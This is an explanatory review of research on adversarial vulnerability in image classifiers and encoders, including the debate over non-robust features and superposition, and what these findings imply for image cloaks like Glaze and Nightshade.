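An encoder responds to faint patterns that people overlook. Researchers have studied why training produces this sensitivity mainly in image classifiers, and they disagree about whether the networks have learned something true about pictures or have a defect. The answer affects whether cloaks should transfer between models and whether better training would defeat them.

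### Faint patterns that predict the right answer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace much of the weakness to the data. They argue that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that predict what the picture shows, and that training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to discourage their use.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

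$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an opponent makes the worst permitted change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the correct label on unmodified images, but not after an attacker makes small permitted changes to them. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 on dogs and −0.3 on cats, and the permitted changes can move it by 0.5. An attacker can then lower its average on dogs to −0.2, which wrongly indicates a cat. A feature that averages +0.8 on dogs would fall only to +0.3 and still indicate a dog.

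To test whether classifiers can learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training picture, they picked a new category, usually a wrong one, and searched for a faint perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose it. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

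In one version they picked the new categories at random. In another, every picture from a category received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might become "cats". A classifier that learned from the visible dogs would then call a clean picture of a dog a cat. The team repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet, and measured accuracy on the clean pictures:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
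|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, one wrong label per category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, everything a person could see in the training pictures predicted the wrong answer, so the classifier must have learned from the perturbations. What it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

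Nightshade does nearly the reverse, since its labels match the visible picture and not the hidden pattern. But its success doesn't show that a denoiser relies more on hidden patterns than on visible ones, because Nightshade's denoiser never receives the pixels. The classifiers in this experiment, by contrast, had to learn from the pixels which patterns to use.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the pictures in each category follow a bell curve. A classifier then effectively measures a change $\delta$ by

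$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\Sigma$ records how much pictures normally vary in each direction. Suppose overall brightness typically varies by 50 levels between pictures and some fine pattern by half a level. A change of one level is a fiftieth of the normal variation in brightness, but twice the normal variation in the pattern. A perturbation budget that counts both changes as equally small therefore allows a change that is large by the classifier's measure.

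### What the replies changed

The journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" might slightly strengthen something a person would recognise as catlike, and a classifier could learn from many such traces. Goh attributed to these traces at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy achieved with random labels.

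The result with one wrong label per category is harder to explain this way. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the robust features in that experiment predict the wrong label, and a faint perturbation cannot reverse them.

Goh (2019) objected in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a feature can meet the definition by combining a useful, robust part with a fragile part that predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied that perturbing such a feature would change only the useless part, so a classifier trained on the relabelled pictures would have failed on clean ones.

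Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a classifier on unperturbed pictures that were all mislabelled, and it also worked on the original test set. Wrong labels can carry information if they come from another model's mistakes. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model trained on that label can learn the same association. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as the same process as in their own experiment, since in both cases the new model learns the features that the old one used. But Wallace's result shows that a model can learn from apparently nonsensical labels even when the pictures are not perturbed.

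Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the hidden patterns are useful for anything besides classification. They made one set of pictures containing mainly a classifier's non-robust features and another containing mainly its robust ones. They trained several kinds of model on each set, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each model had learned. With non-robust features from the Tiny-ImageNet collection, an ordinary classifier kept about 65% of the accuracy it reached with natural pictures, but a diffusion model kept only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%.

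Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training. This is consistent with the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues measured, but it limits their claim that the features are "useful" to that kind of training. The diffusion model was small and worked on pixels, so the result does not establish which patterns Stable Diffusion's encoder uses.

### Defects from data, design and dimension

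*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gave the clearest evidence that some perturbations exploit defects in a classifier rather than real patterns in the data. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that misled one classifier but not others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier could not learn to recognise clean pictures. He also built a simple dataset of squares on which ordinary networks became vulnerable only if the training labels contained errors or the network overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training examples.

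Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only to show that fixing defects in networks will not remove all of the vulnerability, not to blame the data alone. The failure to transfer supports part of their account, since they expect perturbations to transfer when two networks have learned the same useful patterns. In their original study, they trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a standard network. The standard network's perturbations most often misled the designs that learned best from those pictures.

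A network's design also affects how well it resists perturbations. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that two modified versions of the classifier AlexNet resisted them better than the original. One version reduced aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a program shrinks an image without smoothing it first. The other was modified so that its first stage used filters modelled on the primate visual cortex.

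*High dimension* offers a geometric explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the range of pictures that a network assigns to a concept with the range that people would. It reports that the network's range extends in far more dimensions, in tests on several classifiers and on CLIP. A simplified calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a picture has 3,072 colour values, and the pictures that a network calls "cat" form a flat surface of $k$ dimensions with a random orientation. If a picture of a dog lies at distance $R$ from one point on the surface, its distance from the nearest point is typically

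$$R\,\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{3072}}$$

With 20 dimensions, the nearest "cat" is almost as far away as $R$. With 3,000 dimensions, it is only about 15% as far away, so a much smaller change can reach it. The paper concludes that adversarial examples will remain until networks' concepts have as few dimensions as people's. That is a strong claim, because some other property of training could cause both the high dimension and the vulnerability.

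### Features that share directions

Recent work looks at how a network stores features. A layer with $n$ numbers has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. It can represent more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called *superposition*. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the network's reading of feature $j$ as

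$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i$$

where $h$ is the layer's output, $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present, and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is the interference from other features. An ordinary picture contains few features at once, so the sum stays small. But if 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, an opponent who raises all of them by 0.2 adds $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1$ to the reading for "cat". None of these features needs to have anything to do with cats, which may be why perturbations look like noise.

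Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks, controlling how many categories had to share a layer. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps alone, and an ordinary search found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had enough room for every category, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They also found an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange categories that often occur together in the data so that they interfere little with each other. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data allowed separately trained networks to arrange their features differently, but 98% did when the data constrained all the networks to nearly the same arrangement. Attacks can transfer even if the numbers in the layer differ between networks, because rotating all the directions together leaves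 their overlaps unchanged. By the same reasoning, two encoders could produce quite different latents for a painting and still respond to the same cloak.

The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with two numbers before its final step, the overlaps predicted how attacks affected unrelated categories with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one for each category, the correlation was 0.16. Stronger weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, raised the correlation even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

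In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think the main cause of adversarial vulnerability might be superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. When they trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers, vulnerability generally increased with the amount of superposition. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on correctly labeled perturbed examples, reduced the superposition. Using an indirect measure, they found signs of the same reduction in ResNet18, a larger image classifier. But nobody can yet change superposition directly in a network of that size, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

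Superposition also suggests a different explanation for the relabelling experiment. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how the pattern appears in the pictures. Under superposition, the same feature could be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features share its direction. A perturbation towards "cat" would then contain pieces of many useful features, and a new classifier could learn from them.

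A generator's encoder also compresses a picture into far fewer numbers, so its features may well have to share directions too. But neither study tested such an encoder, and compression alone doesn't prove that features interfere in this way.

### Visible cues and model metamers

People and networks can also differ in how they weigh cues that both detect. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly named the shape, while standard classifiers mostly named the texture. Training on pictures repainted in different styles made the classifiers rely more on shape.

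This *texture bias* explains mistakes about visible surfaces better than it explains cloaks. A person shown a cat with elephant skin can see the skin and still decide that the animal is a cat, but she does not notice a faint cloak. The bias may make a classifier depend more on fine patterns, but a generator's encoder has to preserve both shape and texture.

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that greatly alters a network's response. Feather and colleagues studied the opposite, large changes to an image that barely affect its response. A program started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until one stage of a network gave nearly the same output as it did for a natural picture. The researchers call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical to people.

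Volunteers then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised most of those made from a network's early stages but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard visual classifiers and with networks trained without category labels. Training that reduced texture bias did not make the metamers easier to recognise, so texture bias and unrecognisable metamers probably have separate causes.

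Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from the late stages of a standard network. People and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers best. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

Cloaks work because an encoder is sensitive to small changes in an image, not because it ignores differences that people can see. An encoder should also have fewer strange metamers, or images that look unrelated to people but get the same representation, than the last stage of a classifier. A classifier can represent a dog and a patch of noise in the same way, but an encoder's latent has to keep enough information for the decoder to rebuild either image.

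### Which models respond to which perturbations

Captioning models, like people, mostly describe cloaked and poisoned pictures correctly, while the generator learns the wrong style or object from them, so the division is not simply between people and machines. In a controlled comparison, Li and colleagues found that how well perturbations transferred between networks depended more on the kind of training than on the network design. Perturbations transferred well between three different designs that had all trained on labelled pictures, but poorly between two networks of the same design if one had trained on labels and the other had learned to match altered versions of the same picture.

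However, the attacks by Wu and colleagues and by Parekh showed that captioning models are also vulnerable to perturbations. A correct caption for a Nightshade picture mainly means that the perturbation did not transfer to the captioning model. A perturbation computed against that model might well have changed the caption.

PhotoGuard's failure on SDXL suggests that sharing a task does not guarantee transfer either. But the cloaks that Liu and colleagues tested also misled CLIP, which has a different task. A perturbation seems to affect the model it targets and any other model that responds to the same pixel patterns. Task, training data and design all influence which patterns a model responds to, and most tests of cloaks change several of these at once.

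For a cleaner test, researchers could train an encoder and a captioning model on the same pictures, with network designs as similar as possible. They could then compute equally strong perturbations against each model and try them on both models and on people. If the encoder's perturbations still left the captions correct, the difference in task would be the likely reason.

### What follows and what does not

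Two models can agree on every ordinary picture and still represent pictures differently. Take two linear units with weights $w$ and $w+u$, and suppose $u^\top x = 0$ for every ordinary picture $x$. Their outputs are then identical on all of those pictures. After someone adds a perturbation $\delta$, the outputs differ by

$$(w+u)^\top(x+\delta) - w^\top(x+\delta) = u^\top\delta$$

Tests on ordinary pictures cannot reveal this difference between human viewers and models, however many pictures they use. Similarly, a generator that draws dogs well and a captioning model that recognises them may represent dogs differently, and they may disagree on altered pictures even if they agree on ordinary ones.

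Style cloaks show that patterns other than visible brushwork can change what a generator treats as style. This doesn't mean that the generator has no notion of style. Glaze could hardly make a model blend two styles if the model's representations contained no information about style. Similarly, people still have a notion of length even though some optical illusions make them misjudge the lengths of lines.

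Human vision is also not always the right standard for judging features. Ilyas and colleagues call vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small. For a classifier judged only on ordinary pictures, a faint pattern that predicts the answer is as good as a visible one. Li and colleagues suggest a different standard: a feature is truly useful if it helps models trained in several different ways. Human vision is a sensible standard for imitating a painter, because people will look at the result, but a poor one for detecting forged pictures, where patterns that people miss may be the best evidence.

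### What robust training changes

Adversarial training makes networks somewhat more like people. In the experiments by Feather and colleagues, people and other networks recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained visual networks better than those from the standard network. Training with random noise of the same strength did not have this effect. But even the improved metamers from late stages were harder to recognise than natural pictures.

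Resistance to perturbations is also a poor measure of similarity to people. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. The two modified versions of AlexNet resisted perturbations about equally well, but the version with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers.

There is some evidence about style in particular. Engstrom and colleagues compared networks used for style transfer, in which a program repaints one picture to match the style of another. A standard ResNet failed at this, while an adversarially trained one worked. The older networks VGG and AlexNet also worked, but only with their early layers. To explain this, the team measured how far a small perturbation could move a layer's output, relative to the usual distance between two pictures:

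$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\delta}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

A low ratio means that the layer is robust. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet, and the more robust layers generally transferred style better. The team judged the results from example images, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that robust features capture style in a form that people recognise. The same ratio would be useful for a generator's encoder, because it would compare how far a cloak shifts a painting's features with the ordinary distance between the features of two paintings.

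Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, roughly eleven times as much with ten search steps per picture, because the program has to search for a new perturbation for each picture as it trains. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this loss to useful but fragile features that the network can no longer use, while Gorton and Lewis suggest that less superposition leaves room for fewer features. Ilyas and colleagues also describe simple datasets on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so the loss is not inevitable.

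If a generator's encoder ignores every change of up to 8 brightness levels, it also loses real detail that is equally faint, such as the grain of paper or a pale wash of colour. The encoder that Shan and colleagues trained to resist Glaze made the generator's images worse. They tried only one method, though, and an encoder trained from the start to ignore cloaks while keeping visible texture might do better. To train one, a developer would need a measure of visible change more reliable than a cap on pixel values or LPIPS.
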